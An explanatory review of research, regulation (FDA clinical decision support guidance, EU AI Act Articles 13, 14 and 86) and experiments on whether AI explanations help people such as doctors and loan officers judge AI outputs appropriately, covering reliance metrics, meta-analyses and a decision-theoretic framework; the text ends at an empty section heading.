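# Do AI explanations help people who cannot fully evaluate what an AI tells them?

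## The assumption, its premises and who relies on it

An AI explanation is anything an AI system shows with its output to tell the user why it gave that output or why the output is right. Developers offer explanations for several purposes, including debugging and giving people grounds for an appeal. One purpose, letting people judge outputs they could not fully evaluate on their own, has shaped both research and law. The assumption is that a doctor who is short of time, or a loan officer who knows nothing about how a credit model works, can use the explanation to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Reliance means acting on an output, which a person can do without trusting the system, because trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour.

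*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setting in which an AI tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of an acute haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the scan and the highlights and has to decide quickly about treatment. Suppose the tool also explains that the bright area near the left ventricle has the density of fresh blood and lacks the sharp edge of a calcium deposit, which can look similar. If the doctor can see on the scan whether the edge is sharp, she can use the explanation to check the tool's claim. If she cannot, the explanation only makes the claim more fluent, and she may act on it with more confidence than is warranted. A missed bleed can kill the patient, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention.

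### What the user may lack

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person who oversees an AI system needs the power to change what happens, control over their own actions, fitting intentions, and "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when. Explanations affect only epistemic access, so they don't give any power to a doctor whose hospital ignores her objections.

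A user can fall short of that knowledge in several ways. An emergency doctor with little training in radiology lacks the expertise to tell blood from calcium on a scan. A radiologist has the expertise but may have only two minutes to read the scan. A loan officer may have both the skill and the time but lack information, because the credit model drew on account records the officer has never seen. Attention can also lapse, and by the fortieth application of the day an officer may not look for a mistake they could easily have spotted.

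How much an explanation can help depends on what the user lacks. It can supply a missing fact, but missing expertise is harder to make up for, because the user needs some expertise to judge the explanation. A user who is short of time or attention has to use some of it to read the explanation.

Sterz and colleagues, following earlier critics of human oversight, also point out the irony that developers build many AI systems to outdo human experts, and those same experts then have to catch the systems' errors. Experts may still manage this, because people can sometimes recognise a good answer they could not have produced, and they may know things about the case that the system does not. But an overseer's ability to judge the system's answers has to be shown case by case.

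### Kinds of explanation

The main kinds of AI explanation show users quite different things. The examples below all accompany the same recommendation, to refuse a loan.

| Kind | What the loan officer might see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | High debt added 15 points to the estimated risk of default; a long-held job took off 3. |
| Similar cases | Four of the five past borrowers most like this one defaulted. |
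| Counterfactual | With €6,000 less debt, the applicant would have passed. |
| Rationale | "The applicant missed two payments last year and has an irregular income, so repayment is doubtful." |
| Reasoning trace | The model's working text, in which it computes the debt ratio, considers approval and settles on refusal. |
| Two-sided explanation | Against the loan: two missed payments. For it: eight years with one employer and falling debt. |

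A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input moved the model's prediction. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results; the weights in that formula are the scores. SHAP takes the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Each feature's share is its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. If the average applicant has an estimated default risk of 10 percent and this applicant has 34 percent, the scores must sum to 24 percentage points, for example 15 for debt, 12 for missed payments and minus 3 for the job. For images, methods such as Grad-CAM produce a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions that most influenced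 the prediction. The loan officer cannot tell from any of these scores whether 34 percent is a good estimate.

Language models produce rationales and reasoning traces. A rationale is prose that gives reasons for an answer, and it usually argues only for the answer the system has given. A reasoning trace is the text the model produces before its final answer. Some products show this trace in full or in summary. A confidence score alone, like the haemorrhage probability in the CT example, is not an explanation in this sense because it gives no reasons.

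The definition of an AI explanation covers two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to show how the system arrived at its output, and faithfulness measures how accurately an explanation does this. The other is verification, which means helping someone establish whether a particular output is correct. An explanation can serve either purpose without the other. For example, an attribution may accurately show that a model gave great weight to a patient's age without helping the doctor tell whether the patient is bleeding. A language model's rationale may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, but still cite a clinical guideline that the doctor can read to check that answer.

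Research on explanation has tended to concentrate on the first job. According to Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, the field took its present form with a 2016 programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which made users' trust its central aim and brought "post-hoc" methods into the mainstream. These methods explain a finished model from the outside, often using a second, simpler model. Afroogh and colleagues think the project is fundamentally confused. If the simpler model matched the original completely, they argue, the original would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the explanation. They conclude that any explanation people do need is either unfaithful to the model or not known to be faithful. They would instead have domain experts test AI outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

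Their dilemma proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can leave out most of a computation and still correctly identify the one thing a user needs to know, for instance that the model reacted to a label in the corner of the scan. The complaint about the field's output is harder to dismiss. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations. Interactive explanations, which adapt to the user, contributed most to understanding but were the least common.

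### Explanations as cognitive aids

A cognitive aid is a tool that lets a person do a mental task better than unaided memory, attention or reasoning would allow. In medicine, for example, an anaesthetist may see malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to certain anaesthetic gases, once in a career or never. Many operating theatres therefore keep a card that lists the steps in order, with the drug and the dose, so that the anaesthetist can read the procedure instead of recalling it under stress. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist helps prevent more ordinary lapses. The team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies.

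Herbert Simon, the American economist and political scientist, gave the classic account of why people need such help. He argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers have limited knowledge and limited power to compute, so they search until they find an option that is good enough, rather than comparing every option to pick the best. He called this satisficing, and he called rational choice within these limits bounded rationality. When thinking takes a lot of time or effort, stopping early is often sensible.

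Explanations are supposed to relieve the same limits. A heatmap saves the radiologist from searching the whole scan, and a rationale saves the loan officer from working out which of thirty entries on a form matter. However, experts write a checklist in advance and hospitals can test it before anyone depends on it, whereas an AI system generates a new explanation for every case. Often the system that made an error also wrote the explanation, which then repeats the error. A checklist also has its user check something outside it, such as the patient's wristband. Some explanations do this (the CT paragraph directs the doctor back to the edge of the bright area), but others refer only to the inner workings of the model.

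Simon also observed that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so an explanation takes some of the attention it is meant to save. For a satisficing user, an obvious shortcut is to treat the mere presence of plausible reasons as good enough.

### The six premises

The assumption is that people who cannot fully evaluate an AI's outputs are better at telling right ones from wrong ones when they see an explanation than when they see the output alone. It rests on six premises.

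1. The user's limits leave something to gain. Without the explanation, the user accepts some wrong outputs or rejects some right ones, and better judgment would prevent at least part of this. A radiologist who already catches every error of the tool has no use for its reasons, at least for this purpose.
2. The explanation bears on whether the output is right, and the user knows enough to use it. It must contain something that would look different if the output were wrong, and the user must be able to notice the difference.
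3. Checking the explanation costs less than solving the task. If the doctor has to read the entire scan afresh to test the paragraph, she could have read it without the tool.
4. The user does check. An explanation that would expose an error exposes nothing if the user skims it or clicks past it.
5. The user's conclusion follows correctness and not persuasiveness. After reading, users should be readier to accept right outputs and less ready to accept wrong ones. If they become readier to accept both, the explanation has only persuaded them.
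6. All this survives real, costly decisions. People in hospitals and banks work under deadlines and legal liability, with errors that may be rare and feedback that may come late or never, and volunteers in an experiment mostly do not.

The argument needs all six premises, so it fails for a given use if any one of them is false for that use. Meeting some of the premises can also make others harder to meet. Users who know less have more to gain from help but are less able to use it. A developer who shortens an explanation to make it easier to check may cut the detail that would have revealed a mistake.

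How much has to go right for an explanation to help depends on what the person is expected to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The next is error detection, where the person finds faulty outputs and decides whether to override them. The highest is synergy, also called complementary performance, where the person and AI together do better than either alone. An explanation might well help a doctor catch a few bad errors without producing synergy, but only if she reads it and it is relevant to the error.

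### Who relies on the assumption

Oversight specialists state the assumption with some caution. Gaube and colleagues write that explainability and other kinds of transparency "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues write that suitable explanations could "arguably" improve an overseer's epistemic access. Legislators have gone further and built the assumption into rules.

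US law relies partly on the assumption to determine whether some medical software is regulated as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain clinical decision support programs from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the requirements for devices, which can include clearance or approval before sale. To be excluded, a program must meet four criteria. It must not process medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as symptoms and practice guidelines, and it must support or offer recommendations to a health care professional. Fourth, its purpose must be "enabling such health care professional to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them.

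The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this test. Its current reading, which is not binding, is in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a guidance document of 29 January 2026. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they used, and what results it had in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software give the relevant facts about the patient with each recommendation and flag any missing or corrupted inputs. One of FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, names the practice guidelines behind the list, and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. This is about as favourable a case as the assumption could have, because the guidelines exist independently of the software and a kidney specialist can read them.

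FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive tasks does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" for the review. FDA links this to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. This bias can lead clinicians to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because no alert prompted them, and FDA says it gets worse under time pressure. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, earlier guidance treated urgency mainly as a failure of the third criterion. The change ties the time limit more closely to whether a clinician can review the reasons. The CT tool would fail the criteria both because it analyses an image and because it serves urgent decisions, so it remains a regulated device.

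So FDA takes the effort of checking seriously, but it mostly presumes that clinicians can check, will check and will catch errors. In its examples the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or assess the studies. The statutory test concerns what the software is for, and a developer can meet it without evidence that clinicians do the review or catch errors when they do. FDA adds only that in some cases developers may need to run usability tests.

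The assumption appears in three articles of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. All three concern "high-risk" systems, which include tools for assessing creditworthiness and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that a deployer can understand what an output means and make proper use of it. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or a hospital. Article 14 concerns the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system. In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, it requires the system to be supplied to the deployer in a form that enables these people to "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or reverse that output.

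Neither article prescribes a particular kind of explanation, and a provider might comply in part with good documentation and training. Both assume that people who can interpret an output will use it well. Article 14 does acknowledge the danger, since it requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this explicit mention of the bias. But being aware of a bias does not reliably prevent it, and Article 14 contains no measure of how many errors overseers should catch. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the drafters chose a different safeguard, which does not depend on an explanation from the system. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people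 have separately verified it, with an exception for some police and border uses.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The law firm Cobalt places creditworthiness assessment under the earlier date and medical devices under the later one. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their developers change the design significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

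The third provision, Article 86 in the European Commission's text, gives people significantly and adversely affected by a decision, such as refused borrowers, the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most Annex III systems. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This is a demanding standard, because a borrower usually has less expertise and information than the loan officer who rejected the application.

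Article 86 was not itself postponed, but the right it grants has little practical effect for now. In a presentation that the Council of the EU circulated as *Omnibus VII* (2025), when the delay was still a proposal, the European Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until the rules for classifying them apply, so Article 86 binds nobody before then. The final regulation postponed those rules, so a refused borrower cannot use the right until December 2027.

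## How help from an explanation is measured, and what pooled studies show

Experimenters usually test whether explanations help by showing some participants an AI's outputs alone and others the same outputs with explanations, then comparing the two groups' decisions. The results depend a good deal on what the experimenters count as success. Several common measures improve when an explanation makes people accept more of the AI's outputs, right or wrong, which under the fifth premise is persuasion and not help.

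### Trust, reliance and complementary performance

The easiest measure is a questionnaire that asks people how much they trust the system, but their trust doesn't always match what they do with its outputs. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is the best option available. A customer might also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Ratings tended to be higher when participants used the AI's explanations more and lower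 when they used the underlying evidence more. A developer who chose among explanations by questionnaire might therefore favour those that people read instead of the evidence.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Researchers call it human augmentation when a person does better with the tool than without it. Complementary performance is a harder standard, because the person and the tool together must also do better than the tool alone. Suppose a doctor reads 80 of 100 scans correctly without help, the tool reads 85 correctly, and the doctor with the tool reads 83. The doctor has improved by three scans, but the hospital would have had two more correct readings by using the tool alone.

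These definitions judge each decision in hindsight, which can be unfair to the person who made it. If a tool is right 80 percent of the time, the doctor does worse alone, and she cannot tell the tool's errors from its correct outputs, her best policy is to accept every output. She would still count as overreliant under these definitions in one case out of five. An explanation can help her only by giving her some way to identify the errors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* similarly objects that researchers often treat reliance and the quality of decisions as the same thing.

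### Schemmer and colleagues' two measures

Many studies report how often participants accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that participants can agree with advice by coincidence. If a radiologist had already seen a bleed, her agreement with a tool that also found it does not show that she evaluated the tool's output. So they have participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again, a procedure from older research on human advisers. They set aside the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, which leaves four outcomes.

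| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Counting how often each outcome occurs gives two measures:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

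Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a user's wrong answers that she corrects when the AI offers the right one. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of her right answers that she keeps when the AI contradicts them. For example, a loan officer starts out wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right and switches in 12 of them, so her RAIR is 60 percent. In 10 other cases she starts out right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 7, so her RSR is 70 percent. If explanations lead her to switch in 16 of the 20 cases and keep her answer in only 5 of the 10, RAIR rises to 80 percent and RSR falls to 50 percent. She makes two more correct decisions overall, but she has become more likely to switch to the AI's answer whether or not it is right.

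One limitation of the procedure is that people must work on the case and commit to an answer before they see the AI's, whereas the CT tool shows its highlights along with the scan. The measures also leave out every case in which the user and the AI make the same mistake, so an explanation that exposed the shared error would not count as helpful. These may be the most dangerous cases for people who lack expertise, since nothing in their own judgment would prompt them to object.

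### Discrimination and readiness to accept

An explanation can improve discrimination, which is how well people separate right outputs from wrong ones, or it can make people more willing to accept whatever the AI recommends. A single accuracy score mixes these two effects. The following figures are invented to show how.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 75% | 90% |
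| Wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 75% |
| Correct judgments per 100 if the AI is right 80 times | 70 | 77 |
| Correct judgments per 100 if the AI is right 50 times | 62.5 | 57.5 |

A correct judgment here means accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one. If an AI is right 80 times in 100, users without explanations might accept 60 of the 80 right outputs and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for 70 correct judgments. With explanations, they might accept 72 and reject only 5, for 77. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would report a gain of seven points. If the AI were right 50 times in 100, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy by five points, from 62.5 (37.5 + 25) to 57.5 (45 + 12.5). At these rates of acceptance and rejection, explanations raise accuracy only when the AI is right more than 62.5 percent of the time.

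Discrimination has not improved in either case. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 25 points to 15. Without explanations, users accept right outputs at odds of 3 to 1 and wrong ones at 1 to 1. With explanations, the odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the odds of accepting a right output are still three times the odds of accepting a wrong one. Psychologists often use d′, the distance between the two rates once they are converted to positions on a normal curve, and it drops slightly, from 0.67 to 0.61. A user who accepted every output of the better AI without reading anything would score 80, more than the 77 of the users who had explanations. A gain in accuracy alone therefore does not show that an explanation helped anyone evaluate the outputs.

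A 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows a mild version of this pattern. Explanations in ordinary language raised the overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

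The same confusion can arise in reverse. A stern warning that the AI makes mistakes may lead people to reject more of its outputs, both right and wrong. Overreliance would fall, so the warning would look successful in a study that measured only overreliance.

### How studies score reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of answer, so the 22 are among the field's more careful studies. Even among these, they found little consensus on how to score appropriate reliance. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen studies scored overreliance and eight scored underreliance, so at least five scored overreliance without scoring underreliance. Ten used relative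 AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR).

Twenty of the 22 studies had participants answer before seeing the AI's advice in at least some experiments. Twenty used novices, mainly lay people or crowd workers recruited online, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on features or similar examples among the interventions with no clear effect on appropriate reliance. Studies supplemented behavioural measures with questionnaires on confidence, trust, mental effort and usefulness. Raees and Papangelis conclude that high questionnaire scores do not necessarily mean people rely on the AI appropriately.

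### Two early experiments

Two experiments from 2020 and 2021 cast considerable doubt on the assumption that explanations improve decisions. Both used classifiers that language models have long since surpassed, so they are better evidence of how people respond to explanations than of what today's systems can explain.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Half of them predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, using records from COMPAS, a risk-scoring system in US criminal justice. The other half used census data to predict whether people had a high income. Within each half, 50 participants worked without AI, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation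 was a short if-then rule listing facts that would almost always lead the AI to the same prediction, whatever else was in the record. Everyone made 50 judgments and learned after each one whether it was correct.

On the income task, where the AI was right about 84 percent of the time, people who saw its predictions did significantly better than people without AI, whether or not the predictions came with explanations. The difference between the groups with and without explanations was not significant (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69 percent of the time, neither form of help made a significant difference. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but explanations did not significantly change that ability. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI help were more accurate than the AI, and 10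 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

Alufaisan and colleagues point out that they might have concluded from the income task that explanations improve decisions if they had not included a group that saw the AI's predictions without explanations. Comparing people who get explanations with people who get no AI help credits the explanation with everything the AI's answer contributes. Their experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

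In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted that most earlier reports of explanations raising human accuracy came from studies where the AI was much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1 percent, the AI alone 87.0 percent, and people given the AI's help and explanations 74.6 percent. In such a setting, anything that makes people defer to the AI will raise their score. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

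Participants in the study judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87 percent on the beer reviews, 85 percent on the book reviews and 67 percent on the logic questions. Of 1,626 people recruited, about 100 per condition remained after screening. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. One version explained only the AI's answer, another also explained its second choice, and an adaptive version added the second choice only when the AI's confidence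 was low. Participants on the review tasks earned a bonus for exceeding 90 percent accuracy, which they could not do by copying the AI.

The person and the AI together outscored both the person alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not add to the gain. On beer reviews, people in the main study scored 82 percent alone and 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence score. When highlights supporting the AI's answer were added, the score was 88 percent, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). Explanations also gave no significant benefit over the confidence score on the other two tasks. On the review tasks, phrases that one of the researchers chose by hand did no better than the automatic highlights.

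On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the answer was right and lower it when it was wrong, a pattern the averages had concealed. On book reviews, however, the explanation raised accuracy on the AI's errors by 5 percent compared with the confidence score alone. Most people could spot those errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw obvious mistakes learned to be wary. The evidence is limited because the AI made only eight mistakes among the 50 reviews in each set. Still, these opposing effects plausibly explain how explanations can change behaviour a great deal without changing overall accuracy.

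### The meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To put different tasks on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, close to what Alufaisan and colleagues observed, an effect of 0.2 is two percentage points.

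Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine articles that met their criteria among 393 records. People who had an explained AI did better than people working alone, by 0.59. Compared with people who saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, the difference was 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.15 to 0.30, which is consistent with a modest benefit or a slight harm. This second result, which measures what the explanation adds, is based on 11 comparisons with 999 observations in total.

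How Schemmer and colleagues coded the studies weakens the result further. They counted displays of the AI's confidence as explanations, although a confidence score gives no reasons. They therefore classed all of Bansal and colleagues' AI conditions as explained AI, including the one that showed only the answer and its confidence score. This left one of the best-designed experiments on the question with no unexplained condition for the comparison between AI with and without explanations.

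*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a much larger analysis, covering 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It calculates 370 effect sizes, since one experiment can have several conditions and outcomes. Later papers sometimes confuse these counts, as when *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) refers to "370 studies". On average, people with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (an effect size of -0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

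| Effect sizes from the 2024 meta-analysis | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| With an explanation (142) | 0.62 | -0.25 |
| Without an explanation (228) | 0.65 | -0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. Their data support only part of that conclusion. The two rows of the table come largely from different experiments, with different tasks, systems and participants, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than randomly assigning who sees an explanation. For instance, if researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, the comparison could miss a real benefit.

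Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a much larger difference. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment that used the same design for each. People scored 81 percent on classifying bird photographs, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People scored 55 percent on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI again 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, the people who most need help evaluating the AI's answers are also the least able to judge when to overrule it.

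Two newer syntheses are slightly more favorable to explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) finds that explanations add a small gain over AI support alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation did not significantly affect the result.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) turned to generative AI and had AI agents search for, select and code the experiments. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35, although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. This time the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues describe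 this analysis as exploratory and not causal, and they did not correct for the number of factors they tested. The gain over people alone also rises when people simply defer to an AI that is better than they are.

### What an average near zero can hide

Explanations can change behaviour a great deal even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. In the invented example, if the AI were right 62.5 percent of the time, explanations would not change accuracy, even though users would accept 50 percent more wrong outputs. None of these meta-analyses pools acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately, so they cannot show how often this happens.

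Useful and harmful explanations can also cancel each other out across studies. In Schemmer and colleagues' 2022 analysis, the true effect in a further study would be expected to lie between -0.59 and 0.74, a range that runs from clear harm to clear benefit. Results differ even for a single kind of explanation. Of five experiments with feature attributions for individual predictions in their 2023 paper's table of earlier work, two found better reliance, two found worse, and one found no effect. One likely reason is that users can check some explanations more easily than others, which the meta-analyses did not code.

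In some experiments, an explanation has little room to improve people's decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes that researchers first calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do by using all the information in each case than by treating every case alike. In a medical example based on hospital records and chest X-rays, the gain was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline score. When the possible gain is close to zero, a null result is weak evidence that the explanation doesn't help. The choice of participants also limits what researchers can conclude from the averages, since volunteers sorting reviews online risk very little by being wrong, and evidence about doctors has to come mainly from clinical studies.

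Finally, accuracy gives every error the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions a rare mistake can do extreme harm, and that it may be worth keeping a person involved to catch such mistakes even if the AI is more accurate on average. In the invented example where the AI is right 80 times in 100, explanations prevent 12 wrongful rejections and cause 5 wrongful acceptances. If accepting a wrong output does more than 2.4 times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the explanations make the decisions worse overall, even though they raise accuracy by seven points.

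## What a user must lack, and must know, for an explanation to help

Explanations might still help certain users on certain tasks, even though the average effect is near zero. Under the first two premises, the user must have something to gain, and she must be able to recognise something in the explanation as relevant to whether the output is right. Theorists have studied these conditions by asking how much an explanation would help a perfect reasoner and how much it would help a person who knows nothing about the task.

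### What an explanation is worth to a perfect reasoner

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They begin with a decision task, which consists of the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, a utility score for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state before the person knows anything about the case. For example, a loan officer can approve or refuse a loan, the applicant will repay or default, and each of the four combinations has a utility score for the bank. Anything the officer sees before deciding, such as the applicant's file, the AI's prediction or the explanation, is a signal.

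To find the most a signal could be worth, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal agent who knows how often every signal occurs with every state. When the agent sees a signal, it uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected utility. If R(V) is the agent's average score with signal V, and R(∅) is its score when it must treat every case alike, then:

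Value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

No person who sees the same signal can do better on average than this agent.

One might expect the agent to score higher with an explanation than without one. Guo and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that it does not:

R(file, prediction, explanation) = R(file, prediction)

The loan example shows why. Suppose that 34 percent of the applicants with the same file and the same prediction default. The system computes its explanation from the file and the prediction, so all these applicants get the same explanation, and it cannot separate those who will default from those who will repay. The agent puts the probability of default at 34 percent both before and after reading the explanation, and so takes the same action.

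The formal proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that signal A is worth at least as much as signal B in every decision task if someone can reproduce B from A without knowing the true state. An agent with the file and the prediction can compute the explanation, so receiving it adds nothing. An agent who also has the explanation can ignore it, so it does no harm. The agent's score must therefore be the same with or without the explanation. The result also holds for random methods, such as LIME, which randomly alters the input, as long as the randomness is independent of the true state.

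By the same reasoning, the agent does not need the AI's prediction if it can see everything the model used. The agent has little in common with a real user. It already knows exactly how any file relates to the risk of default, which developers of a credit model have to estimate from thousands of past loans. Proposition 1 is therefore not an argument against explanations. As Guo and colleagues point out, anyone who expects an explanation to help people assumes that people fall short of the ideal.

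They distinguish three values that a researcher can estimate in turn.

| Value | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|
| Theoretic | The ideal agent with the file, and the ideal agent with no information about the case |
| Human-complementary | The ideal agent with the file, and the ideal agent who sees only a person's unaided decisions |
| Behavioural | People who get the explanation, and people who get everything except the explanation |

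The theoretic value is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the task. The human-complementary value measures how much useful information a person's decisions leave out, and a person can decide badly without leaving any out. A loan officer who got every case wrong would have a human-complementary value of zero, because the ideal agent could reverse her decisions. Only the behavioural value measures how an explanation affects real users, and it requires a randomised experiment.

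### The biopsy example

Guo and colleagues illustrate the framework with a doctor deciding whether to order an invasive biopsy for a patient. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected score of p, so the ideal agent orders one whenever p is above 0.5.

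The baseline score is about 0.5, which a doctor would get by never ordering a biopsy. The hospital records and chest X-rays raise the ideal agent's score by about 0.12. A gain of that size could arise, for example, if the X-rays identified 40 percent of patients as having an 80 percent chance of disease. Ordering a biopsy for one of these patients raises the score by 0.3 on average, and 40 percent of 0.3 is 0.12.

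They also calculated how well the ideal agent would do if it saw only an explanation and not the X-ray. They tried two feature attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, as well as the most similar patient with the same prediction and the most similar patient with the opposite prediction. The agent would gain more from the similar patients than from the feature attributions, but far less from any of the four explanations than from the X-ray. To get most of the 0.12, a doctor would have to use the explanation to help read the X-ray, not to replace it.

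No doctor took part in this example. The researchers inferred the "disease", heart dysfunction, from two blood tests and simulated the doctors' decisions by applying a rule to findings in radiologists' reports. The human-complementary value also came to about 0.12, which implies that the simulated decisions contained very little useful information. The scoring is also unrealistic because it treats missing a disease as no worse than leaving a healthy patient alone. The figure of 0.12 is an illustration of the method, not an estimate of how much explanations could improve medical decisions.

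### How explanations can help limited people

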